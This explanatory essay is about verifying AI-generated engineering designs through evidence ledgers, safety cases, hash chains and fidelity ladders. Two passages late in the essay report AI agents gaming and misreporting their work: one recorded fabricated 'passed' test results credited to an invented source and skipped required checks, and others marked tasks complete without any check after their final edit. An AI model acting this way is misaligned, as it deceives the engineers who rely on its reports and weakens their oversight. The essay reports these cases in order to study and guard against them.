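# Verifying AI-Generated Engineering Designs: Evidence, the Power to Reject, and Commitment

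## Design claims, evidence and the stages of engineering review

In an engineering design review, engineers decide whether a proposed design meets its requirements and whether the project may spend money on the next step. The practice is long established in fields such as spaceflight and chip design, but the material under review has changed. AI systems now write the code that describes chip circuits, model mechanical parts, lay out circuit boards and draft the accompanying analysis reports, often much faster than a human team could. An AI system in this role is a *generator*. Each design it proposes is a *candidate* until a check or a person accepts or rejects it.

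### Artefact, claim, evidence, decision

In an invented example, a company asks an AI system to make a metal bracket lighter. The system returns a computer-aided design (CAD) file with a 3D model of the new bracket, and a short report that includes the sentence "The AI redesign cuts this bracket's mass by 30% with no loss of strength."

The CAD file is the *artefact*, the thing someone may eventually make. A drawing, a program that generates geometry or the code for a chip would also be an artefact. The sentence is a *design claim*, a statement that a particular design meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. Whatever supports the sentence is *evidence*, such as a computed stress analysis or a test in which a technician pulled a bracket until it broke. The *decision* is what the company does next, which might be to print one bracket for a bench test or to order tooling for fifty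 thousand.

Design artefacts, claims, evidence and permission to build are easily confused. A detailed CAD model is an artefact, not evidence that the part works. A clean simulation is not enough to justify building the part, because that decision also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Several claims can be made about the same artefact, and some may be false. For example, a bracket may be 30% lighter and hold a steady load, but crack after a month on a vibrating motor.

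Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing claims, evidence and stages of review in AI-generated work comes from computer architecture, the field that decides how a chip is organised and how software uses it. Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard and Amir Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind introduced the phrase "Architecture 2.0" in June 2023, in a post of that name on the blog Computer Architecture Today. The post described a way of working that "uses machine learning to minimize human intervention" (Janapa Reddi and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023). An article in the magazine *Computer* followed in 2025, and Janapa Reddi is now writing a book under the same name. The emphasis has since shifted considerably. In the July 2026 text of *Architecture 2.0* (2026), the human architect keeps the power to reject a design and makes the final commitment, and showing that a design deserves trust is now harder than producing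 a plausible one.

The book's definition of a claim is demanding. In Architecture 2.0's *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* (2026), Janapa Reddi writes a claim as a list of nine items, C = ⟨W, B, D, J, K, E, R, M, H⟩, and holds that until a design process names them its output is merely an artefact. The definition is about chips, but it carries over to a bracket without much strain:

| Item | What a reviewer of the bracket needs to know | Is it in the sentence? |
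|---|---|---|
| W, workload or scenario | Which loads, in which directions, how often, at what temperature | No |
| B, baseline | Which bracket the redesign competes with, and how strong that one really is | Partly ("this bracket") |
| D, design space | What the generator could change: the shape only, or the alloy and the manufacturing process too | No |
| J, objectives | What counts as better | Yes (lower mass) |
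| K, constraints | Which limits hold however much mass the design saves | Partly ("no loss of strength") |
| E, evidence | Which analyses and tests support the claim, and which designs failed them | No |
| R, rejection authority | Which check or person can stop the design | No |
| M, commitment boundary | Which next step the evidence is strong enough to support | No |
| H, decision owner | Who answers for going ahead | No |

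The bracket sentence is a claim in ordinary usage, but it leaves out most of its conditions, so it does not yet meet the book's standard for a claim.

### What "no loss of strength" leaves open

"Strength" covers several ways a part can fail. It can yield, which means it bends and stays bent. It can fracture. It can crack slowly under repeated loading, which engineers call fatigue. A slender part can also buckle, which means it suddenly gives way sideways under a load that the material itself could bear.

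Simple beam theory shows how much this leaves open. If the bracket's arm is a flat bar of thickness *b* and depth *h*, with a load pressing down on its free end, its mass is proportional to *bh* and its resistance to yielding in bending is proportional to *bh*². Making the arm 43% deeper and 51% thinner cuts its mass by 30% and leaves its bending strength unchanged, so the sentence is true. But a thin, deep bar tends to twist and buckle sideways, and the load at which this happens is roughly proportional to *hb*³, which has fallen by 83%. Whether this matters depends on the old bracket. If its arm could take twenty times the working load before buckling, the new one can still take more than three times the working load. If the old arm could take only four times the working load, the new one buckles before reaching it.

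In topology optimisation, an algorithm decides where to put material in a given space to best meet stated goals. Without human feedback, it can meet those goals and still return an impractical design. Winn, in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*, gives the example of a joint where eight or more beams meet at one point, and describes an MIT system that pauses to show a human designer the regions that person would most likely want to change. The resulting structures were easier to manufacture and carried higher buckling loads than those designed by the algorithm alone, and the extra step added only 15 seconds to the design time.

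Material data raises a similar problem, because a strength figure measured on rolled plate may not hold for a 3D-printed part in the same alloy. The baseline also matters. If the original bracket was grossly oversized, a 30% mass reduction would be real but easy to achieve.

Janapa Reddi uses the Ariane 5 rocket to illustrate why it matters which loads the evidence covers. Its builders reused an inertial-reference software component that had flown correctly on Ariane 4. That record was good evidence that the component worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a faster trajectory. A value overflowed a numerical conversion that had never overflowed on the older flight profile, both channels shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself about forty seconds after launch.

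### Verification and validation

Engineers *verify* a finished design by checking whether the product meets its specification, and *validate* it by checking whether it serves the need that prompted the specification. In 1984, Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces.

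NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* bases verification on the approved requirements and validation on the concept of operations, a description of how people will use the product. Verification needs proof that the product complies with every "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation takes place under realistic or simulated conditions. The bracket could pass verification by holding every load in its specification and then fail validation because a mechanic cannot get a spanner onto the rear bolt.

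Either kind of check can use a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration, but these are not equally strong. NASA's glossary defines analysis as the use of mathematical models to predict whether a design will comply. A report can therefore describe a bracket as "verified by analysis" when someone has calculated that it should hold but nobody has put a load on one.

Janapa Reddi uses "verification" more broadly in Architecture 2.0's *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026). The word covers mathematical proof, regression tests, comparisons between simulators, warnings from chip-layout software, security reviews and expert judgement. It also covers cautious trial deployments, which NASA would be more likely to call validation. Each check must be independent, meaning that it can reject the claim and does not merely repeat the generator's output. This broad sense suits a process in which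 many different checks can stop a candidate, but it makes "verified" nearly useless on its own, since the word could mean that a file opened without errors or that specialists spent a week looking for faults. To interpret it, a reader needs to know which check was run and what that check could have rejected.

### From concept to production

A design usually passes through a concept stage, where engineers compare rough alternatives, and then detailed design, where they set dimensions, materials and parts. They then build a physical prototype to test. *Sign-off* is the formal decision to release the design to the next, more expensive stage. In production, the maker builds it for use or sale. In practice, engineers often prototype risky parts earlier, and they revise the design when a test fails.

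NASA's version for spaceflight has seven phases, from concept studies to closing the mission down. At key decision points between phases, a designated authority says "go" or "no-go". A project that fails one may fix the problem and try again, or the agency may end it. Early concept studies aim only to show that a mission is feasible and worth having, so nobody expects an optimal design. The preliminary design phase ends with a series of preliminary design reviews, when NASA commits to a cost and a schedule. For projects with a life-cycle cost above $250 million, it makes that commitment to Congress and the White House budget office. From then on, the agency expects refinements rather than significant changes, which become steadily more expensive. At the critical design review that follows, reviewers go through the detailed drawings and test plans, as NASA's *Exploration Systems Engineering*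 describes. This phase establishes the "build-to" baseline from which fabrication starts.

Chip design has similar stages with different names. Designers describe the circuits in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), and software turns that code into logic gates and then into a physical layout. At "tapeout", they send the finished layout to the factory. After that, correcting the circuits can mean manufacturing a new version of the chip.

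Before AI, the people who brought a design to one of these reviews had generally worked on it for months. Reviewers read the drawings and calculations, and could also ask the designers why they chose a particular alloy, what they had tried first and what worried them. Much of the reasoning never reached the official documents. Janapa Reddi observes that in chip architecture it is still scattered across whiteboards, spreadsheets, slides and people's memories of past reviews. That is tolerable when the designer is present and there are three candidates, but it works badly with hundreds. Karthikeyan Sankaralingam of NVIDIA and the University of Wisconsin–Madison has argued on Computer Architecture Today that evaluation, not ideas, now limits the field.

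### What AI does in this work in 2026

Generators now perform tasks at most of these stages. They draft geometry and circuit code, set up and run solvers (programs that compute stresses, airflow or electromagnetic fields), search through many variants, and write up the results. Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, has announced agents that lay out chips, check them against their specifications, and prepare the meshes and code that simulations need. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports that the company calls these agents autonomous but leaves the crucial approvals to people.

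Some of the best-documented results come from chip design. OpenAI used its own models to rewrite circuits for Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and estimates that the changes cut the area of logic cells by about 13% in one main unit and 10% in another. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* reports that the chip went from first RTL to tapeout in nine months, compared with an old norm that OpenAI's head of hardware puts at 18 months to two years. OpenAI also reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area over heavily optimised circuits on AMD's flagship graphics processor.

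Under the four-way distinction, the artefact in the AMD case is rewritten circuit code. The claim is only that the block behaves as before and is smaller, is faster or uses less power than a named baseline. For evidence, the model ran Synopsys tools to check that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour and to measure the trade-offs. AMD then decided to put some of the changes into a design that it sent for manufacturing and to add others to its production files for later versions. For Jalapeño, there is also a working chip, which is strong evidence that the rewritten circuits function. It is weaker evidence for the 13% figure, because a working chip does not provide the comparison with the circuits before the rewrite on which that figure depends.

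A second OpenAI project went less smoothly. Two employees had the company's GPT-6 Astra model design a voice-controlled device almost entirely by itself, including the case, circuit board and built-in software. Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* reports that the design took less than a week and that a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in under a month. Completing the design did not establish that a factory could make the device. The design needed several rounds of revision because the model had not consistently allowed for manufacturing limits, tolerances (how far a dimension may stray from its nominal value) or assembly details.

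Results from BenchCAD 2.0, a test in which models reconstruct parts, assemblies and circuit connections, show why such faults are hard to see. Astra scored 0.59 out of 1 in October 2026. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* reports that, across three leading models, between 83% and 96% of the part types in assemblies that scored zero had the right shape but were in the wrong place. In one clamping mechanism, Astra put all 36 jaws 22 millimetres from where they belonged. On a board with 101 components, it merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply and ground into a single connection. A newer, unreleased OpenAI model has since averaged 0.875, so these errors are becoming rarer, but a reviewer still can't tell from a model's average score or a convincing picture whether a particular assembly contains one.

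### How much belief, and for what

Arguments about whether AI "can design hardware" tend to be unproductive, partly because the question isn't tied to a decision. Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026) more usefully distinguishes prototypes from production runs. An AI-generated circuit board layout can be a shortcut for a one-off prototype, but for most boards people expect validation by several independent engineers and stringent tests before a production run. A layout that is good enough for a prototype could therefore fall far short of what production requires.

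Reviewers of an AI-generated design should ask how strongly the evidence supports each claim and whether that support is enough for the decision at hand. To answer, they need a record of how each result was produced, which Janapa Reddi calls an evidence ledger, and a standard of proof that rises as decisions become harder to undo. The bracket sentence, as it stands, might justify an afternoon of stress analysis, or printing a single part and hanging weights on it. An engineer who relied on it to order tooling for fifty thousand parts would be guessing about the loads, the material and the most likely failure mode.

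## The evidence ledger: what must be recorded for a result to count

Suppose the company with the AI-designed bracket runs the new CAD file through a stress solver, which returns a peak stress of 171 megapascals (MPa). On its own, that number gives almost no support to the claim that the bracket has lost no strength, because a reader can't tell what load the solver applied, what metal it assumed or how much stress would have been too much.

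Architecture 2.0 calls a bare output like this "feedback". It becomes evidence when someone connects it to a decision and records the conditions behind it. For a simulation, these are the workload, the simulator version and configuration, the random seed, the assumptions, the metric's definition, whether the run failed, and the rule for accepting the result. An *evidence ledger* is a running record of such entries, including those for designs that failed.

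### An entry for the bracket

A short entry for the bracket might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new bracket weighs 30% less than the current one and neither yields nor buckles under the rated load |
| Baseline | Current bracket, drawing revision C, 400 g |
| Load case | 1,200 newtons straight down on the free end, steady, at 20 °C (copied from the product specification) |
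| Tools and settings | Solver version 5.2 with 2 mm elements; generator version and prompt on file |
| Random seed | 7 |
| Assumptions | The printed alloy is as strong as rolled plate, which yields at 276 MPa; the bolts do not move |
| Result | 280 g; peak stress 171 MPa; buckles at 3.4 times the rated load |
| Uncertainty | Halving the element size raised the peak stress to 176 MPa; variation in the printed metal unknown |
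| Acceptance rule, set before the search | Peak stress no higher than 184 MPa (two-thirds of yield); buckling at 3 times the rated load or more |
| Failed and rejected candidates | 412 tried: 268 exceeded the stress limit, 97 buckled too early, 31 crashed the meshing software, 16 passed |
| What would overturn the claim | Printed test bars that yield below 264 MPa |
| Decision it supports | Print one bracket and load it on a bench |
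| Decision owner | Lead mechanical engineer |

The ledger records the solver settings because the solver divides the part into small elements, and coarse elements usually underestimate the stress at a tight corner. Here a finer mesh raised the computed stress by 5 MPa, which the acceptance rule allows for. The ledger also records the seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, because a search program normally repeats the same steps when run with the same seed and settings. A hosted language model may still give a different answer the second time, so the ledger also needs a copy of the file the model generated.

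The acceptance rule needs a date because an engineer who sees 190 MPa before writing the rule can easily decide that 200 MPa was acceptable all along. The assumption about printed metal is the weakest part of this entry, and the row on what would overturn the claim gives an inexpensive way to test it.

Architecture 2.0's *Design-Loop Card and Review Rubric* (2026) sets out a similar record in a form that software can check. Workloads, pieces of evidence and rejected candidates get permanent identifiers, so that one record can cite another. Software can confirm that the load case is filled in, but not that the load is correct. The rubric also grades how complete a record is. A level 0 record states only the purpose of the work. Level 1 adds the evidence, the baseline and the failures, and level 2 adds enough detail for another team to rerun the work. Level 3 requires a named decision owner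 and a check that can reject the design and is independent of whoever produced it. A missing field limits the level of the whole record, so a card with no decision owner stays at level 2 however thorough the rest is.

### What the failures add

Two teams could each report a bracket with a peak stress of 171 MPa, one after analysing three designs and the other after analysing 10,000 produced by a generator. The larger search had far more chances to find a design that scores well only because the estimate is wrong, an effect the next section explains. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell which search produced it.

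The reasons for failure are also useful. In the bracket entry, 97 candidates buckled too early and the winner passed narrowly, which suggests that the search thinned the arm until it reached the limit set by the buckling rule. By the beam theory in the previous section, the buckling load is proportional to the cube of the arm's thickness. If the printer makes the arm 5% too thin, the bracket buckles at about 2.9 times the rated load and fails the rule. A reviewer who saw only the winning design would have less reason to check for this.

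The 31 crashes need separate treatment, because nobody knows whether those designs were good or bad. *MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a prototype ledger for AI-generated mathematical proofs that keeps separate categories for proofs that the checker refuted, attempts that ended without a verdict, and learning updates that a rule blocked. None enters the store of accepted results, but an auditor can still see them all. In the bracket ledger, the crashes belong with the attempts that ended without a verdict. If most of the crashes involved the lightest designs, the company may have missed a better bracket, or its generator may be producing shapes that can't exist.

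### From records to an argument

Safety engineers have long connected evidence to claims through an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property. They usually call an assurance case about safety a *safety case*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical and defence industries now use safety cases.

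Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws the argument as a tree. The main claim, or goal, sits at the top, and notes beside it define its terms. A strategy below it divides the claim into smaller ones, and the division continues until each rests on a specific piece of evidence. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The notes specify which pump, what counts as routine use, and that "adequately safe" means its makers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The argument then addresses three hazards separately: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

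A tree for the bracket might start with the claim that it will not fail in service, then branch into yielding, fracture, fatigue and buckling. The ledger entry would support the branches for yielding and buckling, but the fatigue branch would be empty. This gap is hard to see in the ledger because every row has something in it.

Architecture 2.0 describes its evidence ledger as an assurance case for a design decision. This slightly overstates what the ledger provides, because an entry records what happened but may not explain why the result supports the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work in the 1950s underlies assurance-case notations, called that explanation the *warrant*. For the bracket, the warrant would have to include a reason to think that rolled-plate data apply to printed metal.

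### When the conclusion comes first

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the key dangers. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

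Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the RAF had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at its home base had no part in the work, and few knew the case existed. About 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the fatal one, yet officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because the people writing them argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. GSN can have the same fault, since the claim at the top of the tree is usually the conclusion its writers want. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts that were yards long, and warned against taking comfort from their complexity.

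Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the safety case approach itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Hawkins summarises her objection as confirmation bias, meaning that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. This tendency is stronger when they write the case after the design is complete, because changing the design is expensive by then.

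Leveson prefers to make developers follow a prescribed process, and argued in a 2014 mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* that this avoids confirmation bias because nobody chooses which evidence to show the regulator. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A prescribed process does remove some choice from the developer, but whoever writes the process still has to choose the checks in advance, which is harder when a generator produces shapes that nobody anticipated.

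The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as mistaken, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Nimrod is also weaker evidence against safety cases than it appears, because the review concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method, bring the work in-house and rename the documents "Risk Cases", and still calls them invaluable. The accident does show that a large, expensive and well-formatted case can be worthless, which is a serious problem now that an AI system can write one in an afternoon. If the same system also designed the product, it will usually have been told to show that the design works.

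### Recording the doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes keeping assurance cases but making them more rigorous. It requires a thorough search for *defeaters*, reasons part of the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bracket cracking on the test rig. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not support the claim, for example because the strength data come from rolled plate but the part is printed.

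The defeaters stay in the case along with the responses to them. Whoever writes the case can show that a doubt is unfounded, change the design or the argument to address it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt if it would not change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a *countercase*, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. For the bracket, someone would argue as persuasively as possible that it will break.

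They also ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near zero means that the evidence hardly distinguishes between the two.

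Suppose the claim is that the bracket will survive ten million cycles of vibration, and the evidence is that it passed the steady-load calculation. A bracket that will survive might pass that calculation 95% of the time, and one that will crack from fatigue might pass 90% of the time, because the calculation doesn't include fatigue. The measure is then about 0.03. If a vibration test passes 95% of good brackets and only 5% of bad ones, the measure for a pass is 0.9. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers at all. Rough judgements of "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to show that the calculation barely distinguishes good brackets from bad ones.

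In one example, developers had extensively validated a test oracle, the means of judging whether test results are correct, but against the previous version of the system. Without further information, that validation provided no evidence that the oracle was correct for any requirement that had since changed. The same mistake is easy to make in AI-assisted design, because a generator may revise a part many times after the last simulation. The ledger should therefore record the exact file version used in each test.

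Bloomfield and Rushby don't give a threshold for how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method to a case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, says this is presumably because the threshold depends on the use. Hawkins doubts that safety cases need new notations or tools, and recommends a better process, in which the writers look for challenges to each step of the argument before adding the next. Either approach depends on people acting on what they find. Officials approved the Nimrod safety case even though it left many risks unresolved, so a project also needs a rule about which open doubts block approval.

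### Making changes visible

The record is unreliable if someone can later change a rejected candidate to an accepted one, or delete 31 crashes, without being noticed. A tamper-evident ledger makes such changes detectable using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data. The same data always give the same code, and changing a single character gives a different one. This requires a hash function, such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly construct two different records with the same code.

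Each record in the ledger carries the hash of the one before. In this example, the hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate 211: peak stress 171 MPa, passed | none | 4e1a |
| 2 | Candidate 212: buckled at 2.1 times the load, rejected | 4e1a | 90bc |
| 3 | Candidate 213: meshing crashed, no verdict | 90bc | d37f |

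To create record 2, the software joins the previous hash, 4e1a, to the new content and hashes the result. If someone later changes "rejected" to "passed", the record's hash is no longer 90bc, but record 3 still contains 90bc, so a program that checks the chain finds the mismatch. The forger could recalculate the hashes of record 2 and every later record, but this would change the last hash in the ledger, and anyone who had kept a copy of the original last hash would notice. The chain gives outsiders little protection if the company holds the only copies of both the ledger and its last hash, so the company should regularly send the last hash to a customer or auditor.

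MathLedger groups its accepted proofs into blocks and computes one hash for each block, called a Merkle root. It chains these roots together, so changing any proof changes the final hash.

This kind of record-keeping takes little storage or computing time. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) tested a hash-chained ledger on 45 sessions in which one developer worked with AI coding agents between April and October 2026. The ledger held 42,398 events in about 15 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the raw logs. A laptop checked the whole chain in about a third of a second. When the researchers changed one entry in the middle, the check detected it.

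### An unaltered record can still be false

Haddon-Cave complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. A hash check has the same limitation. It establishes *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered the record since it was written, but it doesn't establish that the record was true.

Khan and Kumar K S also measured how often agents' claims to have finished had evidence behind them. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 tasks that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the completion mark. The agents also requested 40 edits, about 1% of the total, that never took effect. A ledger that recorded edits when the agent requested them would have listed all 40 as done, and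 its hashes would still have matched.

These figures come from one developer and one coding product, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere. In this study, "verified" means only that a check ran after the last edit. The prototype doesn't record whether the check passed, so a failed test still counts as verification. The researchers list this as a priority to fix. In the bracket ledger, the equivalent mistake would be to record that the solver ran but leave out the stress it calculated.

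AI agents sometimes fabricate evidence. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that checks every change AI agents propose to an engineering project before saving it. During its development, an agent submitted "passed" results for features it had never tested and attributed them to an invented source, "governance-audit". Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence. A hash chain would not have caught them, because it only detects changes made after a record is saved.

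Nidus now accepts evidence only if it names a registered source, such as the system's own test program or a human reviewer. An agent could still type a registered name, so a single command runs the tests, computes a hash of the test files on the server, which the agents don't control, and records the result. An agent can no longer record a test result without running the tests.

Nidus also rejects work if the record of a required earlier check is missing. It began doing this after one agent, working on an FPGA (a reconfigurable chip), kept skipping the checks that should come before synthesis, the step that turns circuit code into hardware. Each failed run wasted $100 to $150 of cloud computing.

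These rules make the records more trustworthy, but Gorinevski says they depend on the central software being intact, the test programs reporting results accurately, and the people who write the rules being trustworthy. Nidus also can't enforce a requirement that nobody has written down. In one trial, Gorinevski attempted to delete 49 elements from a small test project, and the system blocked 32 deletions. Ten of the other 17 elements were rules that the trial version had left unprotected, but five were connections between components, which revealed a real gap that a new rule has since closed. All the projects came from one organisation, so Nidus has not yet been tested independently.

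MathLedger's first experiments provide even less evidence of truth. They show that the record-keeping works, since an audit of 100 blocks found no problems with their hashes. But they used a synthetic stand-in for a proof checker, so they don't show that any recorded proof is correct. The stand-in's verdicts also didn't block anything, and Abdullah excludes a maliciously designed checker from the threats that the system is meant to resist.

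### A flawless record of the wrong load

Suppose the bracket ledger has no such faults. Every field is complete, an auditor holds the last hash, and a second team reruns the analysis and also gets 171 MPa. The bracket goes into a machine next to a motor that shakes it 50 times a second, and it cracks within a month. The ledger was accurate, but the analysis it recorded assumed a steady load of 1,200 newtons and didn't account for the vibration.

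A more expensive test, such as hanging weights on a real bracket, would not have helped if it had used the same load. It could have simply confirmed the calculation. Architecture 2.0 makes this point about simulation in general, that a more faithful model can still be used to answer the wrong question. The Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, disclosed in 2018, are a related example. For two decades, designers had made processors faster by having them guess which instructions would come next. The chips computed the right answers and passed their functional tests, but the guessing left traces that could leak private data, and the tests didn't check for leaks.

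A ledger does make the mistake easier to find. The load-case row contains the word "steady", and a mechanic who has worked on the machine could object to it in seconds if someone showed them the row. This is a practical reason for Haddon-Cave's recommendation that front-line operators and maintainers play a major part in writing risk cases.

The load case should also have its own evidence. The bracket entry traces the load to the product specification, but not to a measurement. A reviewer could reasonably treat "the bracket carries a steady load of 1,200 newtons" as a separate claim and ask for a day of readings from a sensor on the machine.

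### Evidence that must stay private

The sensor readings might belong to a customer who refuses to publish them. Chip companies have the same problem with circuit code, manufacturing data and customers' workloads. Architecture 2.0 accepts that such material will stay private, but says someone must still be able to audit it well enough to reject the claim. Otherwise a company could protect any weak result by calling the evidence confidential.

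Under the Architecture 2.0 rubric, authors should state how much they are disclosing. They may publish everything needed to repeat the work, publish a ledger with some details removed, or state that confidential evidence exists and who may review it. At the lowest level of disclosure, a public source gives only context, and readers should treat the result as an illustration rather than proof. An author may withhold the content of some fields but must still disclose that it exists and publish its hash.

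For the bracket, the company could publish the claim, the acceptance rule, the solver version and a hash of the vibration file before the review begins. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement would open the file on the company's premises and compute its hash. If the hashes match, the company hasn't changed the file since publishing the hash. The auditor would check that the readings cover the motor's full range of speeds, rerun the analysis and publish the verdict but not the data. The agreement must leave the auditor free to publish a rejection, because outsiders learn very little from a review that can only end in approval or silence.

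Outsiders still have to trust the auditor, since they can't use the hash to check whether the readings are reliable. A hash can also fail to hide a short secret. If the private field contained only a load in whole newtons, a competitor could hash every plausible number until one matched. Adding a long random string to the field before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret too.

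Privacy can also conflict with the need to repeat the work. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of the raw records from their coding sessions. Their ledger contains none, because it stores no messages, commands or file contents. That makes the ledger safer to share, but an auditor can't rerun a stress analysis from it. The company has to keep the original vibration file and the solver inputs somewhere secure for as long as anyone relies on the claim. If it deletes them, nobody will have anything to check against the published hash.

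## The fidelity ladder: cheap estimates, expensive tests and why cheap winners fail

The bracket ledger in the previous section lists 412 candidates. A company can calculate the stress in all of them, but it won't print every one and load it until it breaks. It will use quick calculations to rule out most of them and physically test only the few that still look good.

*Fidelity* is how closely a test or model reproduces the behaviour that matters in the real product. A *fidelity ladder* is a series of checks that runs from cheap estimates through simulation and detailed analysis to physical tests. The lowest rung is usually a *proxy*, a cheap measurement that stands in for the quantity the designers care about.

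### The rungs for a chip and for a structure

| Chip | Typical time per check | Checks a project can afford | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count: add up the arithmetic the chip must do | Milliseconds to seconds | Thousands to millions | Hand formula, such as beam theory |
| Cycle-level simulation: a program imitates the chip one clock tick at a time | Minutes to days | Tens to hundreds | Coarse finite elements: a solver divides the part into a few large pieces |
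| Synthesis and layout: software turns the circuit code into gates and wires | Hours to weeks | A handful to tens | Refined mesh: the solver uses many small pieces |
| Emulation: engineers run the design on reconfigurable chips | Faster than simulation, after some set-up work | Tens | Coupon test: a technician pulls a small standard sample of the material until it breaks |
| Silicon: the factory makes the chip | Weeks to years | Very few | Full-scale test: a technician loads the finished part |

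The times and numbers apply only to chips. They come from Architecture 2.0's *Tools as Architecture Environments* (2026) and *Method Roles* (2026), which offer them as rough guides that a project should replace with its own records. Simulation is slow because the simulator does far more work than the chip it imitates, so simulating a few seconds of the chip's operation can take hours.

Each rung leaves something out. An operation count excludes most of the time and energy needed to move data around the chip. Synthesis gives early figures for area and timing, but it can't show that all the wires will fit or that the final layout will run at the intended speed.

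The structural rungs differ in coverage as well as accuracy. A refined mesh shows the stress at a tight corner but relies on an assumed strength for the metal. A coupon test measures that strength on a plain sample with no tight corners, so it can't replace the mesh, even though it is physical and sits higher on the ladder. Only the full-scale test combines the real material with the real shape.

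### A headset chip that wins on paper

Architecture 2.0's *Running the Lighthouse Loop* (2026) follows three designs for a mixed-reality headset chip up the first two rungs. Janapa Reddi invented the numbers for teaching and chose them so that the design that led on the first rung would fail on the second. The chip can draw at most 3 watts (W) and must process each frame within 8 milliseconds (ms), because the fastest headset displays refresh about 120 times a second.

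The first candidate, a vector extension, gives the main processor instructions that handle many numbers at once. The second is a loosely coupled accelerator, a separate specialised unit that must fetch its data from some distance away. The third is a specialised block that shares on-chip memory with the processor. Energy is in millijoules (mJ) per frame.

| Candidate | Time, by operation count | Time, by simulation-stage estimate | Energy, by operation count | Energy, by simulation-stage estimate | Power | Result |
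|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector extension | 7.6 ms | 9.5 ms | 22 mJ | 24 mJ | 2.5 W | Too slow |
| Loosely coupled accelerator | 4.5 ms | 8.8 ms | 12 mJ | 28 mJ | 3.2 W | Too slow and over the power limit |
| Shared-memory block | 6.0 ms | 6.5 ms | 16 mJ | 18 mJ | 2.8 W | Goes on to a circuit-level study |

The power column shows the energy from the second estimate divided by the time. The same calculation using the operation counts gives less than 3 W for every candidate, so all three designs meet both limits on the first rung, and the accelerator leads by a wide margin.

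The accelerator fails once the estimate includes data movement. Moving about 100 megabytes per frame, at 100 to 160 picojoules per byte, takes 10 to 16 mJ. The second estimate adds 16 mJ to the accelerator's energy per frame but only 2 mJ to the shared-memory block's, whose data stay close to where the chip uses them.

The surviving design ranked second on the operation count. If the team had kept only the leader, it would have had no design left after the simulation. All three candidates reach the second rung because the team may use the operation count to rank them but not to reject them. Advancing every candidate is practical with three. With 10,000, the first check has to reject most of them, so its mistakes matter much more.

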